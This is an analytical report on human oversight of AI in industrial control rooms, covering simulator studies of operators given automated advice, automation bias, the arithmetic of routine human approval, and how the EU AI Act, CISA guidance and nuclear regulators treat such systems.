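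Predictive maintenance is worth more on an unstaffed offshore platform than on land, because ten days' warning of a sticking valve is enough to put a technician on a scheduled flight. False alarms also cost more, because a technician at an ordinary plant can clear many of them with a short visit, while the same check on the platform requires either a helicopter trip or enough extra sensors to avoid one.

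### Language-model agents

*OperAItor*, the 2026 proposal for language-model agents that respond to a chemical plant's alarms, would give software a broader job than FKDPP has. It is still research, and official guidance already advises against letting such models make safety decisions. To contain such an agent, an owner would have to specify every piece of equipment it could command and in what circumstances, since limiting the travel of two valves would hardly be enough.

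The route taken at Yokkaichi would also be less informative. FKDPP made the same decision about 17,500 times while operators watched. If an agent advised on alarms at a plant with 500 kinds of alarm, and ten alarms sounded each day, operators would see about 1,800 recommendations in six months, an average of fewer than four for each kind. Most would concern common faults, so the operators might never see the agent's advice on rare ones before someone proposed to let it act alone.

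## Experiments with operators who receive automated advice

Operators at Yokkaichi judged thousands of recommendations before the controller took over their valves, but no plant would deliberately give operators bad advice to see whether they noticed. Experimenters can do that in a simulator, and they can also give advice to one group and withhold it from another, which is hard in a plant with a single control room.

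### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Chidera Amazu and colleagues had 92 people run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, gave each group one more kind of help than the group before it, and analysed the results of 87 people.

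| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfiltered | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Every participant faced the same three faults. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. Nitrogen fills the space above the methanol. If it stops flowing while a pump draws methanol out, the pressure drops, and air can get in and form a flammable mixture. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and turn down the pump in the meantime.

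In the hardest fault, the cooling failed in the section that recovers heat from the reactor's product, setting off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair this from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a field operator was assumed to need to fix the cooling.

The AI described in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used two models. The first, a probability model that experts had built from the physics of the plant, detected the fault and selected the procedure steps that applied at that moment. The second, trained by reinforcement learning, suggested an exact setting for the valve. A box on the screen showed the cause and the steps, and its button blinked whenever the advice changed.

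### Faster on the simpler faults

In both of the simpler faults, participants with AI advice reacted and recovered the plant sooner than those who had only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. They also faced fewer alarms. In the second fault, their sessions ended with less serious consequences. Their error rate was no lower in either fault, and in the simplest one hardly anybody failed, with or without the AI.

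During the alarm flood, the advice made no significant difference to errors (p = 0.176) or consequences (p = 0.276). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect. Prioritised alarms did seem to help, as group 2 made fewer errors than group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor running for longer (p = 0.002).

These results need some caution because the researchers ran 96 tests and mention no correction for running so many. At a threshold of 0.05, about five would look significant by chance. 25 did, so most are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0005. The AI group's shorter reaction and recovery times still pass, but both results for prioritised alarms fail. This correction is harsh when many of the measures overlap, as they do here,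 but an error-rate result with a p-value of 0.034 is still only suggestive.

The "overall performance" score adds little to the evidence. In the two simpler faults, the researchers calculated it from recovery time, so a group that recovered faster automatically scored higher. The accuracy measure, on which the AI group did better in the second fault, is also flawed because the researchers filled in six missing values with zeros, which count as perfect scores on a squared error.

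The early warning may also have saved more time than the advice did. Timing began when the fault occurred, and the AI could identify the cause before the first alarm sounded. Operators who learn of a fault earlier will usually react earlier, even without advice on what to do. A fifth group, with an early alarm but no advice, would have separated the two effects. Without that group, the experiment is at least as much evidence for early detection as for recommendations.

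Reaction time did not help predict who would fail in either of the researchers' two statistical models. People who opened more of the plant's displays failed less often, but this is a correlation, and able participants may have looked around more. The results suggest that the AI's clearest benefit, faster reactions, did not determine whether people failed.

### Why the alarm flood was different

One likely reason the advice did so little in the alarm flood is that there was no fix to recommend. The participant could only hold the temperature down and wait, whereas in the simpler faults the AI could shorten a long procedure to the few steps that would solve the problem. Abbas and colleagues also observed that people found it hard to follow the recommended settings precisely while so many alarms were arriving.

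The experiment was also too small to show a moderate benefit. If 36 percent of people succeed without AI advice, the advice would have to raise success to about 75 percent for a standard test with 21 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the improvement. The experiment would probably have missed an improvement to 50 percent, which would be well worth having in a real control room.

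The two statistical models also give different pictures of the flood. These are their estimates of the chance of success.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

A Bayesian network estimates how the chance of each outcome depends on several other variables, while logistic regression adds up a weighted score for each person and converts it to a probability. *Managing the unexpected* emphasises the Bayesian figures and suggests that paper procedures with prioritised alarms may work better than more advanced tools in complex situations. But the logistic regression ranks the AI group first. That ranking is also weak evidence, because the model treats the group number as a single quantity, which favours a steady rise from group 1 to group 4. Neither model's results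 are strong enough to justify buying or rejecting an advisory system.

### Advice treated as the right answer

*Managing the unexpected* reports no case in which the AI gave wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended settings as "ideally optimal" for the experiment and measured each person's error as the difference between their settings and the AI's.

Counting departures from the advice against participants makes sense only if the software is right. If some of the advice were false, the measure would penalise participants who noticed. Abbas and colleagues support their assumption by showing that people who departed further from the advice had worse outcomes. This could be because the advice was good, but it could also be because people who were already struggling failed to keep up with it.

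Their paper covers 47 people, apparently those in groups 3 and 4 of the larger experiment, which would make it a second analysis rather than a replication. It adds measurements from eye trackers, smartwatches and questionnaires. People with the AI spent more time looking at its suggestions and less at the written procedures. They rated their workload lower but also scored lower on situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening in the plant. The abstract nevertheless says that the system increased situation awareness. This may refer to a finding within the AI group, where awareness was higher among people who acknowledged the advice more often and found it easier to understand.

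Among participants given the same AI, some followed its steps and ignored the procedures, some used only the procedures, and some compared the two. When Abbas and colleagues compared a few individuals, one who relied on the procedures took longer and had more alarms than one who relied on the AI. Because the AI's advice was always right, checking it could only add time, so a comparison like this can't measure the benefit of checking.

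### Software that predicts the operator's failure

Abbas and colleagues propose software that would monitor the operator as well as the plant. It would estimate from the plant's logs whether the operator was about to fail, and if so would offer more help or ask permission to take over. *Managing the unexpected* describes a Bayesian model with a similar aim. The model classified about 90 percent of attempts correctly, compared with 72 percent for always predicting success, and identified 78 percent of the failures.

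The model's best predictor was the number of alarms, which the researchers counted over the whole session. In the alarm flood, they defined failure as reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm, so every failed session had at least one extra alarm. A model in a control room would have to make its prediction halfway through, from fewer alarms, and would probably do worse. It would also be most likely to offer a takeover when there were many alarms, which is when the AI in this experiment helped least.

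### False diagnoses in a space capsule

A series of experiments in Berlin did include false advice. They used a simulator called AutoCAMS, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. It represents a space capsule's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until something breaks.

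When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and the participant has to work out which of nine possible faults it is, such as a valve stuck open or a failed sensor. The participant then orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds, and controls the affected system by hand in the meantime. If the repair was the wrong one, the warning light stays red and the participant must keep controlling the system by hand.

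An automated aid can supply the diagnosis. The participant can check it by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to confirm or reject the diagnosis, so checking takes some effort but anyone can do it. The participant also has other work, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

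In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues compared four conditions, using 56 engineering students.

| Condition | Diagnosis | Choice of actions | Carrying them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person | Person | Person |
| Diagnosis only | Aid | Person | Person |
| Diagnosis and advice | Aid | Aid | Person |
| Full support | Aid | Aid | Aid, once the person confirms |

While the aid worked, people with more automation dealt with faults better and had a lower workload. When the aid stopped working, those who had used full support had trouble returning to manual control. That fits Bainbridge's argument about practice, although these students had lost only whatever skill they had acquired during the study.

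Manzey and colleagues found that people who received only a diagnosis were as prone to rely on it uncritically as people whose aid did everything, although they had expected people to accept a false diagnosis more readily when the aid did more of the work. An owner who limits software to diagnosis may therefore preserve operators' skills without making operators better at noticing a wrong diagnosis.

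### What people had checked

Psychologists use two overlapping terms for this kind of reliance. Complacency is too little monitoring and checking of an automated system. Automation bias, which CISA's guidance also warns about, leads people to follow wrong advice (commission errors) or fail to act because the software raised no alert (omission errors).

Manzey and colleagues report that 21 percent of participants followed a false diagnosis in one earlier AutoCAMS study and 75 percent did in another. These figures differ too much for either to be quoted as the rate at which people follow bad advice. The higher figure comes from a study with only 24 participants. If all of them received the false diagnosis, 18 followed it, and the true rate among similar people could plausibly be between about 55 and 88 percent.

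The simulator recorded which readings each person opened before accepting the diagnosis. Most of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened every reading they needed to check it. So the main problem in these studies was incomplete checking, even though the necessary readings were a few clicks away.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that checking the readings does not always stop people from following wrong advice. Some participants saw readings that contradicted the aid and decided to trust it anyway. Others opened the right readings but did not take in what they showed, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. Bainbridge had made a similar point about operators who copy down numbers without noticing them. A control system that makes operators open certain displays before accepting a recommendation would prevent some errors, but operators could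 still open the displays without paying attention to them.

Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose that an aid is wrong once in 50 diagnoses and each check takes 20 seconds. An operator who checks every diagnosis spends about 17 minutes for each false one they find. That is a good use of time in a quiet control room, but when other alarms are waiting, the time might be better spent on them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for an operator's attention, which is also when the operator is most likely to want advice.

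### Training and experience

An obvious way to discourage people from relying on the software without checking is to let them see it fail. Manzey and colleagues report that participants who had never experienced a failure of the aid, for instance in training, were more likely to rely on it without checking. They also found that a failure affects people's later behaviour more than a period of reliable service does.

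But experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some participants to faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and only told others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms watched the system more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and followed false ones just as often. Trainers would probably have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately, which they can do only for the kinds they have thought of.

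The review finds complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, so this behavior is not limited to students. It also reports that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, though training may lessen it, since it did reduce some errors in Berlin. In mammography, false advice made radiologists of every level of experience less accurate, although the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it.

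Manzey and colleagues also describe a study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, in which an aid diagnosed whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. Some pilots received only the diagnosis, and others also received a recommended response. Both groups did better than unaided pilots when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the aircraft's movements contradicted the false advice. Wrong advice did more harm when it included a recommendation. This conflicts with the AutoCAMS result, where the amount of support made no difference to automation bias. Pilots in icing conditions have little time, which may be why they found a recommended response harder to resist.

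### Better while it works, worse when it stops

Small studies have produced conflicting results. In 2014, two of the Berlin researchers and two American colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from process control, aviation and other fields. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by how much they automated and compared that ranking with how well people performed.

The analysis used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down completely and people had to take over. Ignoring ties, this means the more automated of two systems gave better results about three times in four while it worked, and worse results about two times in three after it broke down. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation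 increased. These declines seemed most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing the action.

This is the best available summary, but it has several limitations. The result for breakdowns has a p-value of 0.031 in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that more automation can only do harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. Rankings also don't show how large the gains and losses were, so a plant's owner can't use them to judge whether the gains outweigh the losses. Finally, everybody notices a complete breakdown, so the result may not apply to a confident false diagnosis.

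Tired people seem to face the same trade-off. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) compared two aids. In the meta-analysis, this study shows better routine performance with the more automated aid but worse performance after the aid failed. Night shifts are therefore a good reason to install such an aid, though losing it during one is risky.

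Lorenz and colleagues found the reverse in an AutoCAMS study of an aid that acted by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within a fixed time. After a breakdown, people who had used this aid did better than those whose aid only gave advice, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice also affected the results. Still, the study suggests that more automation could keep people better informed if the aid carries out the actions and they use the time they gain to check its diagnoses.

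### The case against routine intervention

The evidence about automation bias supports two opposite conclusions. One is that operators need better training and displays so that they catch more false advice. The other is that if operators miss false advice so often, asking them to approve every action adds delay and very little protection.

People also reject good advice. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a paper on time pressure, reports two experiments in which people with an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. At Three Mile Island, the automatic protection responded correctly and the operators overrode it.

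A little arithmetic shows when an operator's approval helps. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the software is right, *k* the share of right advice that the operator accepts and *c* the share of wrong advice that the operator catches and corrects. Together they are right in this share of cases:

*rk* + (1 − *r*)*c*

Suppose that the operator accepts 95 percent of right advice and corrects half of the wrong advice.

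| Software is right | Software alone | Software and operator |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 94.6% |

When the software's advice is correct more than about 91 percent of the time, this operator makes the results worse, even though someone who catches half of all false advice is not careless. As the software improves, the operator has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to override correct advice.

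The table counts all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally serious. When the software is right 99 percent of the time, the operator wrongly rejects about 50 good recommendations in every thousand cases and corrects five bad ones. Requiring the operator's approval is then worthwhile only if following a bad recommendation does at least ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If the operator catches only a quarter of the bad recommendations, following one has to do about 20 times as much harm. A fire can easily be that much worse than a few hours of lost production. But where a separate shutdown system already stops the dangerous mistakes, the operator's approval mostly protects production, and the case for requiring it is weaker.

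The argument against intervention also depends on knowing how reliable the software is. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is wrong less than once in a hundred cases, an owner needs about 300 independent cases without an error. A controller that makes a decision every 15 minutes makes 300 in just over three days, but consecutive decisions are so alike that the test takes much longer. An agent that advises on each kind of alarm about seven times a year would need roughly 40 years. Routine approval is therefore easiest to give up for frequent, repetitive adjustments and hardest for rare emergencies.

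### What would settle it for a given task

To choose between the two views for a particular task, researchers would have to compare the software alone, operators alone and operators with the software on the same cases. The formaldehyde experiment did not test the software alone. Researchers would also have to include some wrong advice and report separately how often operators rejected good advice and how often they caught bad advice. They would need to record which readings operators opened, and include a complete breakdown.

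The timing of the advice is also worth testing. In the experiments on time pressure, the aid reduced the harm from hurrying only if its advice came after the person had made their own assessment. PSEG's staff had suggested much the same order for pump diagnoses. Working this way takes longer, so it suits a thirty-day forecast better than an alarm.

Participants in these experiments should be working operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment that sought people with substantial expertise in running a grid and tested them in a realistic replica of an electricity control room. Because of Covid restrictions, they were tested individually rather than as a team.

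Most experiments are also too short to show how people's behaviour changes. Someone may be curious or suspicious in the first hour with an advisory system, but after six months may accept its advice without thinking or ignore it altogether. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such advice, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose measuring four effects. An invented example illustrates these, using the share of simulated faults that operators handle correctly in the sixth month.

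| Operators' experience | Faults handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Never had advice | 70% |
| Receive advice for the first time | 82% |
| Have had advice throughout | 76% |
| Had advice until now, then lost it | 62% |

The immediate effect is the gain from receiving advice for the first time, here 12 points, and it is all that a one-day trial would find. The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, here a loss of 6 points. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 6 points, which is what the plant would get. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it, here a loss of 8 points.

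Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four with four groups of people: one receives advice throughout, one never receives it, one starts receiving it at staggered times, and one stops receiving it at staggered times. They show that the common alternative, switching advice on and off at random for the same person, can give misleading results, because someone who has used the advice may behave differently even when it is off.

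The method assumes that the advice one person receives does not affect another person's decisions. In a control room it will affect them, because operators work side by side and hand over to the next shift. Researchers would therefore have to assign whole crews, not individual operators, to each condition, and a plant with five crews has too few for a convincing trial. Several plants would need to take part, using simulators for the false advice and the rare faults. They would also have to leave the software unchanged for months, because the method assumes a fixed algorithm.

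## What current rules require of human oversight

In the Berlin experiments, many people accepted a false diagnosis that they could have exposed with a few clicks. Recent rules on AI nevertheless rely on people to catch its errors. Three documents matter most for plants: the European Union's AI Act, the guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued on 3 December 2025, and a 2024 paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States. Only the AI Act is law, and its duties for the kinds of software discussed here start in December 2027 at the earliest.

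### Duties under the AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. It divides them between the provider, usually the company that developed the software, and the deployer, which uses it. At a plant, the deployer is normally the plant's owner, which is also the provider if it built the model itself.

Article 14 covers design. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to do five things:

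1. understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the plant's owner to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The owner must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the AI system, and tell affected workers about it before using it. If the owner has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, the owner must notify the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

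These duties address most of the conditions for a meaningful intervention, but neither article specifies how much time a person needs. Until a court rules on this, providers have no set minimum time to give operators. A court might well decide that a person cannot "effectively" oversee a controller that acts faster than they can respond.

Article 14 requires the stop button to halt the AI system safely, but it does not mention the plant. Stopping the AI at Yokkaichi would have left an operator adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. On a narrow reading, a controller that freezes its valves has halted safely even if nobody on shift can run the column. A more sensible reading would also consider the plant's condition, since the article's purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety. The duty to suspend a dangerous system also helps only if the plant can run, or shut down, without that system.

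Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the five demands, since the experiments suggest that an operator can know about the bias and still accept a false diagnosis. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce.

Owners must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is short for judging a forecasting model. In the earlier example of 500 machines, random inspections found a missed fault about once every three years, and the owner would need the old logs to work out why the software missed it.

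### Whether the Act covers a failure forecast

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex's entry on infrastructure, as summarised by Austria's telecommunications regulator RTR, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent safety assessment.

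Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the EU redefined in July 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that software that at first seems unrelated to safety can qualify because of the consequences of its failure.

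In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft treats infrastructure software as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is a "critical entity", a status under a separate EU law on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one gas company and not at another.

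Suppose a gas network with this status uses a model to predict when a compressor will fail. One of the draft's six safety functions is detecting maintenance needs that may directly compromise physical integrity if ignored. A worn bearing that could break the shaft and release gas seems to fit. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, puts predictive maintenance for gas pipelines outside the high-risk category. The page's reasons are that the software does not directly control safety functions and that the existing safety systems still work independently.

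The example and the definition are compatible if a model's classification depends on what else protects the machine. A compressor with its own vibration shutdown and relief valve stays safe without the forecast, so the model is probably not high-risk. If the owner removes the shutdown because of the model, or cancels the inspections that would have found the wear, a missed fault could lead directly to an accident, and the reason for the exclusion no longer applies. The turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya apparently had no automatic trip for vibration in 2009, so a model monitoring it would have been hard to exclude on these grounds.

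An owner who makes that change may also take on the provider's duties, because the Act assigns them to anyone who alters a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A maintenance manager who buys software to plan repairs and later uses it to replace a safety inspection could make the company responsible for the design of a model that somebody else built.

The supplier's description of the software matters too, and the Commission counts sales material as part of it. A supplier can't advertise software as a way to prevent explosions and then avoid the Act by excluding safety uses in the terms of service. If the supplier consistently describes the same software as a way to save money, the software may fall outside the purpose test, but the test of what happens when the software fails still applies.

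The infrastructure route does not cover chemical reactors, because Annex III does not list chemical plants, however dangerous they are. That leaves the product route, which Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe for machines and robots. A forecasting model built into a reactor's protective equipment might qualify if that equipment needs independent assessment. A model that runs on a separate server, reads data from the historian and advises engineers probably would not, because it is not part of an assessed product.

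| Software | Probable status under the Act and the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Forecast for a critical gas network's compressor, which has an independent shutdown system | Not high-risk |
| The same forecast, once the owner relies on it in place of the shutdown system | High-risk |
| Forecast for a chemical reactor, run on a separate server | Not high-risk |
| Forecast built into a reactor's independently assessed protective equipment | High-risk, as part of a product |
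| Learned controller on a chemical plant's distillation column | Not high-risk, unless it is a safety component of an assessed product |

Article 14 may not apply even to a product that qualifies. The Act lists product laws in two groups, and Article 14 does not apply directly to products covered by one of them. For products covered by the other, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because product law already gives equal protection. The Commission cannot use this power to limit the owner's duties under Article 26.

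A European copy of the Yokkaichi controller would thus probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though the plant handles flammable chemicals and the draft applies those rules to software that adjusts traffic lights. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the legislators' reasoning that failures of the listed infrastructure can endanger people on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life. Dangerous chemical plants also have their own European safety law, though it was not written with learned controllers in mind.

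### An exemption because somebody checks

The draft's electricity examples are harder to defend because a supplier could honestly describe the same product as high-risk or not. The draft lists software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures, but not when it detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them.

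Software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is also outside the category. The Commission reasons that the software only adds to the operator's options, and that a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which are more dangerous than false ones if the operator has come to depend on the software.

The draft thus treats the operator's check as evidence that the software has no direct safety function. Yet Article 14 warns of automation bias particularly in systems that give people information or recommendations. An owner could avoid the duty to make checking workable because an operator is expected to check the output. The Commission could fix this by asking what would happen if the operator believed a wrong output, including a false "all clear".

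### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many existing systems will remain exempt after that. McCann FitzGerald says that infrastructure software in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although the draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026. An owner who installs a model before the cut-off could therefore use it for many years without these duties, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Retraining a model on new data probably would not count as a significant design change, while moving it from advice to closed-loop control presumably would. Neither answer is certain, and owners who need to retrain a model regularly will face the question often.

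### A generator with thirty days' warning

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it covers plants that the AI Act leaves out. The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false data.

They also say more than the Act about how a person might catch an error. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also suggest that owners set thresholds for going back to conventional control, and add the AI's possible failures and how to bypass it to their existing safety procedures. The agencies come closest to a requirement about time when they warn that a problem under active control can escalate before the operator notices.

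In the guidance's fictional case of a generator forecast, the owner hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and to raise overall equipment effectiveness by 10 percent. This is a business case, so it doesn't need everything a safety case would, but it still has some large gaps when measured against the five conditions for a meaningful intervention.

| Condition | What the generator example includes | What it leaves out |
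|---|---|---|
| A warning | Reliable detection 30 days ahead | How many failures the software may miss |
| A correct picture | Sensor readings, maintenance records and alarms with context | A check that does not use the same data |
| Enough time | The 30 days | How long parts, a crew and a shutdown take to arrange |
| A workable action | Teams that schedule and carry out repairs | A spare generator, or a plan if the repair must wait |
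| Authority and skill | The teams and owners involved | Who can stop the generator if the others object |

Only the warning is close to complete, and even that is doubtful because some faults show no signs 30 days ahead. The pump at Salem showed signs of damage for about 20 days before staff stopped it. Tracking the example's targets would not reveal these gaps either. Better planning of most repairs could cut downtime by 25 percent even if everyone ignored the one warning that came before a serious accident.

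The example requires erroneous alarms to be rare. Elsewhere, the agencies advise owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, which is a stricter test. Suppose a company has ten generators, each of which develops a serious fault about once in ten years. The software assesses every generator monthly, catches 90 percent of faults and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy machines. Each year it would raise about 2.4 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. One false alarm every five months is rare by most standards, but nearly three-quarters of all alarms would be false. Staff would also have only about one true alarm a year to learn from.

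### The nuclear regulators' four regions

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC focus more on time. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) classifies AI by how much it does without people and how serious its failure would be.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little human involvement |
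|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one: the most flexibility | Region two: less time for people to respond |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region three: people can verify the output before anyone acts on it | Region four: people may be unable to verify it in a reasonable time |

In region three, which might include software that helps maintain safety systems, the regulators call for a robust verification process. In region four, which includes uses such as AI in control and protection, they do not count on a person to catch the error, so either the AI has to work or more robust equipment has to limit the damage when it fails.

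The regulators also describe how predictive maintenance can cause unintended harm. In their example, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies work the owner could drop. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often and so does the reactor, which puts extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. If the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one trip a year to three raises the expected frequency of a failed shutdown from once in 10,000 years to once in about 3,300.

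The nuclear regulators' example shows that a bad forecast can make an accident more likely even if it doesn't affect the plant's independent safety systems, because the plant has to use them more often. The Commission does not account for this risk in its pipeline example, where it treats such systems as a reason not to worry about the forecast.

The regulators add that nobody can yet quantify the failure probability of an AI component. An owner can use HSE's rough figure of one failure in ten for an operator when calculating the plant's risk, but has no comparable figure for a learned model. The regulators therefore look to the surrounding design for safety, for instance by having conventional equipment limit what the AI can do. They also advise owners to consider how people will recognise the need to intervene, how control will pass to them, and when it may return to the AI. They warn that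 a person who has come to trust a reliable system may stop monitoring it and "is no longer an effective backup".

The joint paper is formally neither a requirement nor guidance. This matters less than it might, because owners of nuclear plants must already demonstrate that they have controlled their risks, whatever technology they use. In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification might help. The NRC has since been working with French and German organisations on software for analysing text, such as plant incident reports, not for use in the control room. ONR and CNSC appear not to have issued requirements for AI in nuclear plants since the joint paper.

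### Presence, ability and proof

| | EU AI Act | December 2025 guidance | Nuclear regulators' paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned | A warning about fast escalation, with no minimum | Whether people can verify the output in time, with no minimum |
| Information | Staff must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output | Other sensors, and monitoring on existing displays | Displays that support a handover, and possibly alarms for doubtful performance |
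| Authority | The owner must assign people who have it | Clear roles, and the ability to disable AI features | A description of people's roles and their ability to intervene |
| Proof | The provider must show that the design meets the requirements | Tests of the AI | A documented safety case, with no set test of a person's response |
| Legal force | Binding on high-risk systems | Voluntary | None of its own |

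None of the three explicitly requires a trial to show that a person can act in time. The AI Act comes closest. It requires the provider to design for oversight and the owner to assign someone competent, but an owner could appear to comply by naming a well-trained operator who accepts every recommendation. The December guidance describes in detail how to test the AI, first on test equipment and later in the plant, but describes no equivalent test of the people who are supposed to correct it.

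*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists understanding, awareness of automation bias and the ability to override among the key requirements of Article 14. A written exam could test whether operators understand the system's limits, but testing whether they override it when they should would require a trial with false advice, as in Berlin.

Older rules that don't specifically address AI are stricter. NUREG-1852 calls for a timed demonstration by a real crew, and IEC 61511 calls for a tested and documented response from anyone who is part of a safety instrumented system. Both call for proof because the owner has claimed that someone's action will make the plant safer. An owner who says an operator will catch the AI's mistakes is making the same kind of claim, and there is no good reason to accept it on weaker evidence.

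### "Human in the loop" as a label

Without a test, the rules are open to a criticism that Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make in *Humanwashing*. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes AI appear safe without explaining what the person can see or change. The term "humanwashing" comes from greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are.

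The word "loop" has two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means giving them information, usually without expecting them to act. In a control loop, sensors supply information and instructions go back to the equipment. A company can say that a human is "in the loop" when that person only receives information, and let its customers assume that the person has control. NSA (2025), one of the agencies behind the December guidance, lists a human in the loop for critical decisions among its main recommendations, but its summary does not explain what that person must be able to do.

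Wilson and colleagues also describe how the label can be legally useful. Some European data protection rights apply only to fully automated decisions, so adding a person to the decision can remove those rights. They make a similar point about a proposed EU law on AI liability, which has been withdrawn. The operator's role has some of the same effect in the Commission's example of the outage warning, where it helps take the software out of the high-risk category.

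They cite other researchers' evidence that people often add little. A survey of more than a hundred studies found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, including on decision tasks. The shortfall was clearest where the AI was better than the person, which fits the earlier arithmetic on routine approval. These studies covered many kinds of decision, so they are weak evidence about any particular control room.

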